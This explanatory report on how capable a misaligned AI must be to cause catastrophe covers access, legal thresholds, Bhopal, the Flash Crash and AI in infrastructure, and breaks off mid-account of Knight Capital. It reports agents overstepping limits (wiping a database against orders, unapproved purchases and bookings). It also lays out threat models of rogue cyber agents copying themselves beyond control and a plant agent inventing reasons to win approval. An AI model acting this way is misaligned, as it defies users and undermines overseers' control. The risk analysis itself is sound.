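# How capable must a misaligned AI be to cause a catastrophe?

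## What a capability floor is, and which catastrophes it is measured against

A misaligned artificial intelligence is one that acts on an objective its developers or operators did not intend. Researchers who fear that such a system could cause a catastrophe have mostly had very capable machines in mind, often ones that surpass people at nearly every mental task. Others argue that much weaker systems would be enough, because existing weapons, industrial plants and computer networks can turn a small action into a large disaster. Governments can concentrate on the few companies able to build superhuman systems if only those are dangerous, but if weaker systems are enough, the danger may already exist wherever someone has connected software to something hazardous.

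How dangerous a system is depends on its access as well as its capability. Capability is what a system can do by its own skill, and access is the accounts, permissions, tools, equipment and authority through which it can act. A twenty-line program that opens and shuts a valve at a chemical plant has almost no capability but a great deal of access, and it could kill everyone on the site if an engineer typed in the wrong pressure. A system that outperforms every living scientist can hurt no one if it runs on a sealed computer with no network and nobody reads its output.

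Very few systems in use are fully sealed, because that requires that nobody read their output. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how AI failures might lead to disaster, points out that even a text-only interface gives a system indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations.

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides access more finely into "affordances", the resources and openings through which a system could affect the world, and "permissions", its authorisations to use them. A system might have a working connection to a social media site, for example, but permission only to read posts, not to publish them. The playbook also mentions a coding system that wiped an entire production database after its user had explicitly told it not to make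 changes. Deleting a database takes little skill, but the system needed a live connection to it and the power to alter its contents, and somebody had given it both.

Capability and access are not fully independent, since a sufficiently capable system might obtain access for itself. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. A weak system is unlikely to manage this and gets almost all its access from people who chose to grant it, so the danger from weak systems depends heavily on where organisations install them.

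Misalignment is separate from both. The valve controller counts as misaligned because it regulates pressure towards a number that nobody at the plant intended, and so does a large neural network that has learned an unwanted goal in training. A system that does exactly what a malicious user asks is a case of misuse. Stix and colleagues also set apart what they call pure malfunctions, which they think might occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem. This distinction is useful for a large model, since a wrong goal could shape its behaviour in many settings while a glitch might not recur. It matters little for twenty lines of code, where a specification error, such as a wrong number in a settings file, would cause the same explosion as a malfunction, such as a stuck sensor.

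### Defining the floor

The capability floor for a given harm is the least capability with which a system has a non-negligible chance of causing it, given the system's access and the defences it meets. In symbols:

floor(H) = min { c : P(harm ≥ H | c, a, d) ≥ t }

Here H is the size of the harm, c is the system's capability, a is its access, and d is the defences, which include mechanical safeguards, human supervisors and emergency services. The tolerance t is the probability, over a stated period such as a year, at which people are no longer willing to ignore the risk. The expression is this report's own shorthand, not a standard term in the field.

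Suppose, using invented figures, that the valve controller issues one dangerous command a year and that a safety interlock (a device that blocks hazardous commands) misses one such command in a thousand. The chance of a disaster is then about 1 in 1,000 per year. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, the controller exceeds it, and the floor for this harm at this plant is close to no skill at all. A second interlock of the same quality would lower the chance to 1 in a million if the two fail independently, and the same controller would then be within the tolerance. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that protections which appear separate may fail together when they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions, so the real chance would probably be somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

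The claim that "a system this weak could never cause a catastrophe" is therefore incomplete until the speaker specifies the harm, the access, the defences and the tolerance. It can also go out of date without any change in the system, because the floor falls when a company connects its software to more equipment and rises when it adds working safeguards.

Human extinction necessarily involves mass death, so it cannot be more probable than mass death. At any fixed tolerance, the capability floor for extinction is therefore at least as high as the floor for mass death, though the definition does not determine how much higher. However, people might reasonably insist on a far smaller chance of extinction than of an industrial disaster, and a stricter tolerance lowers the floor. Permanent disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, falls outside this ordering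 because it could in principle happen without any deaths, so its floor has to be worked out separately.

The floor is the lowest level of capability at which the danger appears, but some systems well above it may be safer in the same job. A somewhat cleverer valve controller, for example, might detect that the pressure setting makes no sense and shut the plant down. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that the same new skill could help a system catch mistakes in one setting and make it more useful for causing harm in another.

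### Why capability is not one number

The formula simplifies by treating capability as a single quantity. A real system has many skills, and there is no agreed way to add them up. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" as the capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to control them, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is "conceptual shorthand".

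The thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves show the same difficulty. Stix and colleagues compare two that were in force in 2025, both for AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was whether a system had been used to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. Nobody has a way to convert between a threshold based on a job and one based on the pace of a field. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities a system would need to escape human control, or on how strong any of them must be to become critical. Researchers also disagree about whether a system that survives and adapts on its own would have to copy itself. There is no accepted method for judging a system that falls slightly short of several thresholds, although Sienicki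 and Sienicki think that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a workflow combines them.

The floor is more accurately a set of skill profiles. A profile belongs to the set if it reaches the tolerance for the harm in question, but would no longer reach it if any skill were weakened and none strengthened. A single harm may have several such profiles. For example, an excellent programmer that cannot hold a conversation and a highly persuasive system that cannot program might each find its own route to the same harm. Both would then belong to the floor, and it would make little sense to ask which is less capable.

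"Subhuman" is also a poor description of an AI system, because a system's abilities can be very uneven. A chess engine can beat the world champion but cannot understand a sentence of English. If "subhuman" means worse than an ordinary adult at everything, it describes hardly any AI system in use, since even a simple one usually does something faster or better than people. If it means worse than people at something important, it describes nearly all of them, including the most advanced. It is also often unclear which people the system is being compared with. A system may write code better than most professionals but worse than the best specialists, and have no prospect of matching a government laboratory with a thousand staff. Claims about weak systems are easier to test when they specify which skills are missing and whether the comparison is with an average person, an expert or a large organisation.

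Published definitions of losing control of AI differ on how capable the system must be. Stix and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that some researchers appear to tie the risk to systems more intelligent than humans, while others refer explicitly to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell specifies only a "sufficiently capable machine", which could imply a low floor or a high one. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the view that superintelligence is always necessary, because a system need not outperform people at everything to hold a role where its errors have serious consequences. They add that this does not show that current or moderately capable systems could bring about an existential outcome. To show that, someone would have to describe a credible path to a particular permanent endpoint and explain why safeguards, survivors and attempts at recovery would all fall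 short. That seems the right burden of proof, and meeting it is much harder than showing that a weak system could kill many people.

### From fifty deaths to extinction

The word "catastrophe" covers events that differ in size by many orders of magnitude, and the lowest official thresholds are fairly low. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, gives the text of California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The law concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, a level of harm that a bad factory fire can reach. The harm has to arise from a single incident, so small losses that add up over time would not count. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack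 or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A misaligned system could meet either of the last two conditions without a criminal directing it.

New York has adopted nearly the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and enforcement begins on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's figures for casualties and damage, and excludes losses in share value. A program that set off a stock market crash would therefore not meet New York's definition through those losses alone.

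These numbers were negotiated and don't reflect any difference in AI technology between 51 casualties and 100. An analysis from the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the California bill set the threshold at more than 100 people. The New York bill of June 2025 set it at 100 or more, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025).

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which the company assesses dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times the one in the two state laws. A system could cause harm that counts as a catastrophe under Californian law but falls well short of OpenAI's definition.

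Above this level, catastrophes are defined in words rather than figures. Stix and colleagues cite a US statute that describes a global catastrophe as an event "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Humanity could still recover from such an event. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "existential" for three permanent outcomes. Extinction means that no living human remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it. The authors stress that disempowered people might still be numerous and even prosperous.

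The same authors give a formula that keeps the severity of a disaster apart from its permanence. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E any of the three permanent endpoints, and Q the probability of avoiding all three once the catastrophe has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

To use invented numbers again, if such a catastrophe had a 1 per cent chance and humanity had a 99 per cent chance of surviving it with its future intact, the first term would be 1 in 10,000. An argument that weak systems can cause terrible disasters is relevant to P(C) but not to Q, which depends on how well survivors, institutions and supplies hold up, and on whether anything continues to work against them. The last term covers routes without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual handover of decisions that people later find they cannot reverse. Permanence also needs separate evidence because,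 as Sienicki and Sienicki note, a society's failure to recover by some date does not show that it never could.

### Degrees of loss of control

The thresholds described so far measure damage. Stix and colleagues also consider persistence, which reflects how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They combine this with severity, which reflects how many people an event affects and how badly, to derive three grades of loss-of-control events.

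- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience, but easy to contain at little cost. The wiped database belongs here, and so does a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking, when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage or suffering that people can contain in the end, though perhaps at great cost. A military escalation that leads to mutual bombing is one of the authors' examples.
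- **Strict loss of control**: maximal and permanent harm, notably human extinction.

Stix and colleagues take the boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided how large an event had to be to count as national in scale. Its highest economic threshold was $1 billion, which they adjust for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They don't consider Deviation to be loss of control, strictly speaking, but they allow that some small incidents may be early warnings of larger ones.

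They reviewed 130 works by other writers and identified 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Eight of these fell in the Bounded range and four ended in extinction. The least costly came to about $30 billion, more than twenty times the national threshold, so the literature contains little concrete detail about disasters just above the legal thresholds, where weak systems seem most likely to matter.

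The grading provides useful vocabulary but rests on rough measurement. The authors use a single estimate of economic cost as a proxy for both axes, so the plot cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but impossible to stop. This matters here because a simple program could plausibly do great damage in a moment and then not resist being switched off. A purely economic threshold can also differ from a legal one. An incident that killed 60 people and damaged little property would be catastrophic under California law, but might still rank as a Deviation. The authors left out human disempowerment because they judged it too uncertain to include.

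### Possible, likely, or the main danger

People who argue about weak AI systems are often defending different claims. The most modest is that such systems *can* cause a catastrophe, meaning that the floor for some harm is low. One credible pathway is enough to support this claim. A stronger claim is that weak systems are *likely* to cause a catastrophe, which requires evidence about how many of them are in dangerous positions and how often the defences around them fail. The claim that weak systems would be the *main source* of catastrophic risk from AI is stronger in a different way, because assessing it also requires estimating the danger from powerful systems.

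Suppose all the world's weak systems together had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a mass-casualty disaster, and highly capable systems had a 1 in 100 chance. Weak systems could then cause a catastrophe, would probably not do so in any given decade, and would account for about 1 per cent of the total risk. If the powerful systems did not exist yet, or if their owners kept them under excellent control, the weak ones would account for nearly all the risk from AI, even though they were no more likely than before to cause a disaster. Evidence that settles one of these three claims can leave the others unsettled.

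Lawmakers have had to take a position on this, if only implicitly. The California and New York statutes apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though training compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do. The statutes therefore exclude a twenty-line valve controller and any language model below the threshold, whatever its owner has connected it to. California's legislature explained that it wanted to address the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. But according to AGORA's copy of the law, legislators acknowledged in the opening findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may be needed if they do.

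## The argument from weapons, plants and power grids that already exist

A weak AI system would not have to invent a weapon to cause a catastrophe, because people have already built many things that could do the damage. An arsenal or a chemical plant is a destructive lever: it can release far more harm than the effort needed to set it off. The argument that weak systems are dangerous for this reason has four premises:

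1. The world already holds devices and materials that can kill very many people.
2. Setting them off takes far less skill than building them.
3. People will give AI systems access to some of them, or the systems will obtain it.
4. The safeguards around them will sometimes fail.

All four premises could be true without showing that a weak misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, because each could be true of a different device. AI systems might have access to electricity forecasts, for example, while the tanks of toxic gas sit behind hardware that no program can reach. The conclusion requires at least one device that is deadly, easy to set off, within an AI system's reach and poorly guarded.

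### What people have already built

One of the deadliest industrial accidents in history happened at an ordinary commercial plant. On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticide, leaked from a Union Carbide factory in the Indian city of Bhopal. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, puts immediate deaths at 3,800 or more. He also reports estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades.

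Official figures are lower. The 1989 settlement between Union Carbide and the Indian government was based on a figure of about 3,000 deaths, and the government later raised its count to 5,295, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023). But *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, a 2023 study of survivors' children, gives a toll of up to 30,000. Even 3,000 deaths is about sixty times the 50 casualties specified in the California and New York laws.

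Pathogens already held in laboratories could also be used to cause mass harm. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak went no further because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. A contagious pathogen to which few people were immune could do much more damage. However, laboratories keep their samples in locked freezers, and a program can't open them just by gaining access to the inventory. Designing a new pathogen is a separate problem that requires specialist skill.

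Power cuts kill less directly, for instance when heating or medical equipment stops working. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, attributes as many as 90 deaths to the New York blackout of 2003, which lasted 29 hours and affected some 50 million people. It attributes about 700 to the Texas grid failure of 2021, though the state's official count was 246. On these figures, the 2003 blackout killed roughly one in 550,000 of the people affected, whereas Bhopal immediately killed about one in 130 of the half a million people exposed. Unlike a cloud of gas, a grid failure also leaves engineers some time to fix it before most of the harm occurs.

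Water systems and dams are also candidates. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025) lists both among the physical systems that can harm people. It was published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and agencies from five other countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control such systems.

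The plants and power grids considered here could cause mass casualties, but none of them threatens humanity as a whole, because each can only hurt people within its reach. Nuclear arsenals could kill far more people.

### How much skill it takes to set them off

Bhopal seems to fit the second premise well. Designing and building a plant that handled methyl isocyanate took a multinational company, but the disaster apparently began without any skill, when a faulty valve let about a ton of cleaning water into a storage tank.

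But the faulty valve might have done much less harm at a well-maintained plant. According to Broughton, the tank's refrigeration unit had no coolant because the plant was using it elsewhere. The scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, had been off for three weeks, and the flare, another safety system, had been out of service for three months. The skill needed to set off a hazard therefore depends on the protections around it, and some protections are very hard for software to overcome.

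No system, however clever, can reprogram a mechanical interlock that has no data connection. But many interlocks now run on software, and engineers sometimes bypass them during maintenance. CISA and ASD's ACSC list safety-process bypasses among the significant risks of bringing AI into operational technology.

An air gap, which is a complete physical separation between one computer network and all others, can keep out an AI system trying to get in from elsewhere but doesn't protect against one that the operator has installed inside. AI also gives companies a reason to connect isolated networks to the internet, since some new industrial devices have built-in AI that may need a connection to work. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the plant's network for the AI system to analyse, so that the system has no permanent route back in.

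Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must act together before a dangerous step can go ahead. This is a strong defence against one confused person or one faulty program. It is weaker if both people rely on the same AI system for their information, because an error in that system would mislead them both. It would also lose much of its value if a company let an AI agent fill one of the two roles.

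Manual operation is the simplest barrier, since software cannot turn a valve that only moves by hand. Staff can also take over by hand when an automated system misbehaves, if they still know how. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose those skills, and recommend that any process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control.

So the second premise is true of a weapon, plant or power grid that has no protections. If it has working protections, using it to cause a catastrophe may take considerable skill, or may be impossible through a computer alone.

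### When safeguards fail together

Neglect is one reason safeguards that look separate may fail together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant has three safeguards and each is out of order a tenth of the time. If they fail independently, all three will be out at once a thousandth of the time. But if one plant in fifty is so neglected that none of its safeguards work, the chance that a plant has no protection is at least 1 in 50, which is twenty times as high.

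The Bhopal plant was neglected and running at a quarter of its capacity, and in July 1984 its managers were told to close it and prepare it for sale. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes cuts to staffing, worker training and the maintenance of safeguards at the money-losing plant. A shortage of money could therefore weaken several safeguards at once. The paper adds that large German and Japanese chemical companies would not store methyl isocyanate in large tanks.

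The same shortage could tempt a company to replace operators with cheap automation. The plants with the worst safeguards might then also be the most likely to leave an AI system unsupervised, and the four conditions would occur together more often than by chance. This is speculative. However, CISA and ASD's ACSC note that many sites rely on older equipment that makes AI hard to integrate, and run-down plants presumably have more of it than most.

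### How far operators have let AI in

The clearest example of direct control is at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, owned by the oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that several of its AI agents were running the plant's acid gas removal, the process that strips carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which they learned by trial and error to maximise a score, and introduced them in three phases. It reported that the plant was using 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the unwanted gases), and that operators had to intervene much less often.

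These are a supplier's initial results, and the evaluation was still under way. The case still matters because the agents already control hazardous equipment, even though they are narrow optimizers that understand nothing outside one process. Yokogawa connected them to the plant's existing control system so that the system's safety functions would still apply. Fadhili therefore supports the third premise but not the fourth.

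In most published examples from electricity control rooms, a person still makes the decision. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies, shows an alarm tool that combines language models with grid software. When the frequency falls, for example, the tool proposes adjusting power stations' output and waits for the operator to answer yes or no. *Enline* (2026), from the European electricity trade body Eurelectric, describes an agent that runs analysis tools and briefs grid operators, who would otherwise have to start and interpret each study themselves. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from the grid software company OATI, reports on a 2026 panel where California's grid operator and others discussed their experience of deploying such systems. OATI acknowledges that a single wrong recommendation can cascade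 into an outage.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with international partners, states that AI agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. If that description is accurate, some organisations already use agents for riskier tasks than the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends, since its accompanying notice advised limiting them to low-risk tasks.

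The type of AI also matters. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, operators typically use predictive models close to the machinery and language models in business networks, where a mistake is less likely to have physical effects. The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

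The third premise has good support if "access" includes making recommendations, and some support if it means direct control. Most of the detailed accounts come from suppliers and industry bodies, which have an interest in publicising success. None of the accounts shows how common direct control is, or describes an AI system in charge of a large toxic store with no independent safeguards, which is the combination the argument depends on.

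### Why operators might hand over more

MIRI's essay argues that AI systems will not need to seize infrastructure, because people will hand it over willingly. Companies connect AI to their tools and databases to save money, and each improvement soon becomes the minimum standard. The essay gives the example of two investment firms with equally good trading systems. One has staff check every recommendation, while the other follows its system without checking. If the systems outperform human traders, the second firm can make many more trades and will earn much more.

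Taking the access away would then be difficult. A hospital that saves twice as many patients with AI's help could not stop using it without letting people die. A general shutdown would also require agreement between people who do not trust one another. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and the government instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

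The essay assumes that the system people eventually hand control to will be superintelligent, and it concedes that today's systems are not powerful enough to threaten humanity. It therefore supports the third premise but not the conclusion about weak systems. Its explanation of why people grant access also applies to weaker systems, since the agents at Fadhili only had to be good at one job to be worth installing.

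But the pressure to remove human checks is probably weaker in a chemical plant than in a trading firm. Trading rewards speed, whereas a plant may gain little by skipping a check, and one explosion could cost more than many years of energy savings. A plant manager can also disconnect one agent much more easily than governments can agree to shut down AI everywhere.

### Systems that would break in

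A system might also take access that nobody gave it. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect states to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. States would use them to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, because the prospect of civilian deaths is a powerful means of coercion. Small states might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed their leadership. Dubber and Lazar worry that competition would lead states to deploy these agents before testing them properly, and that one could then escape control.

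They consider rogue software more dangerous than a rogue robot weapon, which would eventually run out of fuel and ammunition. Software could copy itself across many networks, and defenders might never know whether they had found every copy. They write that a single rogue robot weapon is "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophic loss of control, though industrial accidents can also kill thousands of people, as the one at Bhopal did.

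For this to happen, a state would have to build the agent and lose control of it, and the agent would have to plan reliably over long operations. Dubber and Lazar call this autonomous decision-making the weakest link, technically possible but not yet a fact. The copies would also have to keep working while spread across slow, unreliable connections, which they think is an engineering problem that well-resourced states could solve within a few years. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent by 2025, although AI agents have since broken into real organisations' networks during tests that went wrong.

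The paper also responds to the objection that AI agents are too brittle to operate alone. It argues that computer networks are easier to handle than the physical world, because network traffic follows well-specified rules and agents don't have to interpret ambiguous sensor data. Another objection is that defenders would notice large models copying themselves, and the paper replies that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without being detected in time. Both replies are reasonable, but they only show that an agent could get into a network and stay there. That access would not let it disable a mechanical relief valve, for example, because the valve does not depend on the network.

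The damage an intrusion could do therefore depends heavily on the condition of the infrastructure. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual overrides and non-digital backups, and say that existing infrastructure often lacks them because of their cost or because operators trust their outer defences. If they are right, a successful intrusion could do serious damage. But a system that can find weaknesses in unfamiliar networks, write its own code and plan a long campaign is already quite capable, though far from superintelligent. This supports a moderate capability floor, whereas the valve controller from the previous section would need almost no capability.

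### An agent with operator rights

Even a weak AI system might cause serious harm if it did not have to break in. Suppose a plant stores a large amount of toxic liquid under refrigeration. The company gives an AI agent the same access as a human operator and scores it on energy costs and on how rarely production stops. The score leaves out the neighbours' safety because everyone took it for granted.

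Agents make this kind of mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant whose user had asked it to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

The plant agent discovers that refrigeration uses a lot of electricity and tries to turn the cooling down. The first barrier is a limit in the control software on how warm the tank may get. If the agent's account cannot change that limit, a weak agent will get no further. A much more intelligent one might find a flaw in the software or persuade an engineer to raise the limit. But if the company gave the agent an engineer's account, the agent could raise the limit itself without any extra intelligence.

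Next, the agent may need an operator's approval. A weak agent can only submit its request, but a busy operator may approve it, especially if the agent's last thousand requests were sensible. A more capable agent with the same faulty objective could improve its chances by inventing a convincing reason. Here too, more access would make the skill unnecessary, for example if the company dropped the approval step to save time.

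If the operator approves, the tank begins to warm. A separate safety system, with its own sensors, detects the rising temperature and switches on backup cooling. If this system has no connection to the control network, the agent cannot alter it. Extra intelligence would help only if the agent could persuade a person to disable the safety system. If the company had put both systems on one network, perhaps because that was cheaper, an agent with more access might be able to alter the safety system directly.

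Suppose the backup cooling fails as well. The remaining protections are relief valves and a scrubber, and the agent can't stop a working valve from opening, however intelligent it is. But whether these protections work may depend on what else the company has asked the agent to do. CISA and ASD's ACSC discuss at length the use of AI for predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when equipment will need repair. Even without knowing what a scrubber is for, an agent that also schedules repairs might postpone work on it for months, because repairs stop production and the scrubber adds nothing to the agent's score.

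Once the gas is outside the plant, the number of deaths depends much more on how many people live nearby and whether anyone can warn and treat them than on an AI's intelligence or access. Most of those who died immediately at Bhopal lived in a poor settlement next to the factory, and according to Broughton, the city had no emergency system for mass casualties.

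## Simple programs in tightly coupled markets and computer networks

A refrigerated tank warms slowly, so someone at the plant may notice the problem before gas escapes. People often have much less time to catch a problem in markets and computer networks. A program that trades shares or installs software can act thousands of times before anyone works out what is wrong, and other programs may react to each of those actions. Very simple programs have caused losses of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars this way.

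### Perrow's theory and its critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that two properties make a system prone to disaster. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts affect one another in ways its operators cannot foresee. The second is tight coupling, which means that steps follow one another so quickly or rigidly that operators cannot delay a step, change the order or replace a missing part.

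Either property is manageable without the other. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since staff can postpone a lecture if two departments' plans clash. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways, so engineers can anticipate most failures. If a system has both properties, a few minor faults may combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. The operators may make matters worse by trying to fix a problem they have misdiagnosed. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, describes his view as pessimistic, since it holds that a major accident in such settings becomes more likely over time, whatever people do to improve safety.

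Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some hazardous organisations have excellent safety records. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, and called them high-reliability organisations. Staff there train constantly, report small errors and keep backups. Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires strict central control while complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, and that no organisation can do both. The Berkeley group found that crews switched between the two, following the hierarchy in routine work and, in an emergency, deferring to whoever had the most expertise.

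Perrow thought air traffic control had become safer because better organisation and technology had made it less complex and less tightly coupled, whereas the Berkeley group credited the people who ran it. Both explanations could be true, and it is hard to choose between them using safety records, because Perrow could always answer that the accident has not happened yet. But high-reliability methods need people who have time to notice a problem and respond, and automated trading may give them only seconds.

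### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010). The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

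At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the summary of the regulators' findings and a newspaper account, identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. Investors were already nervous about European debt that day, and the value of orders waiting to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

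The company used an automated selling program with a single rule. It aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time:

sales this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded last minute

If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If trading doubled, it would try to sell 9,000, even if the price had collapsed. This rule makes sense when heavy trading means there are many buyers. It often does, but trading can also be heavy because traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

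High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and seldom hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all, and the rising volume made the mutual fund's program sell faster. The price fell by about 3 per cent. High-frequency programs then began trading with one another for lack of other buyers. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

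At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, more buyers came in, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-Mini lost 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, then gained 6.4 per cent in the next 23. Several of the paper's authors began the study while working for the CFTC.

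The trouble in individual shares was just beginning, because many firms had set their trading programs to pause after sharp price movements so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but so many firms withdrew at the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders were then matched with placeholder quotes, which dealers had posted at absurd prices only to satisfy a duty to quote continuously, so some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The main indices, which had been down more than 4 per cent before the plunge, ended the day down about 3 per cent.

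### The dispute over causes

Many people criticised the regulators for emphasising one large seller, and the exchange contested their report (Fortune, 2016). The exchange argued that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the fund was selling. The second figure is weak evidence that the selling did little harm, because the program was designed to keep its sales at about that share of volume however much damage they did.

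The summary of the findings contains evidence for both sides. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The program sold about 35,000 in that time, which was more than the entire difference. But it sold the rest of its 75,000 contracts by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. Its selling therefore seems to have mattered a great deal when there were few buyers and much less once they had returned.

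Kirilenko and colleagues studied records of individual accounts and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by buying or selling the last contracts available at a given price before slower traders could. In the final version of their paper, they reported that the relationship between price movements and high-frequency traders' holdings stayed the same as the market fell, but changed for slower market makers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. This matters to the argument about weak systems because the high-frequency programs appear to have done harm while behaving much as they did on ordinary days.

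A British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, also played a part by spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept $170 million to more than $200 million of sell orders priced slightly too high to be filled. These made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders, and Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the market. The program's orders may have helped make the market fragile, but they were gone by 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began.

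### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a simpler failure than the Flash Crash, which did not require any single program to malfunction. Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function would still stop.

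In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. This would have been safe if Knight had deleted the old function from every server, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

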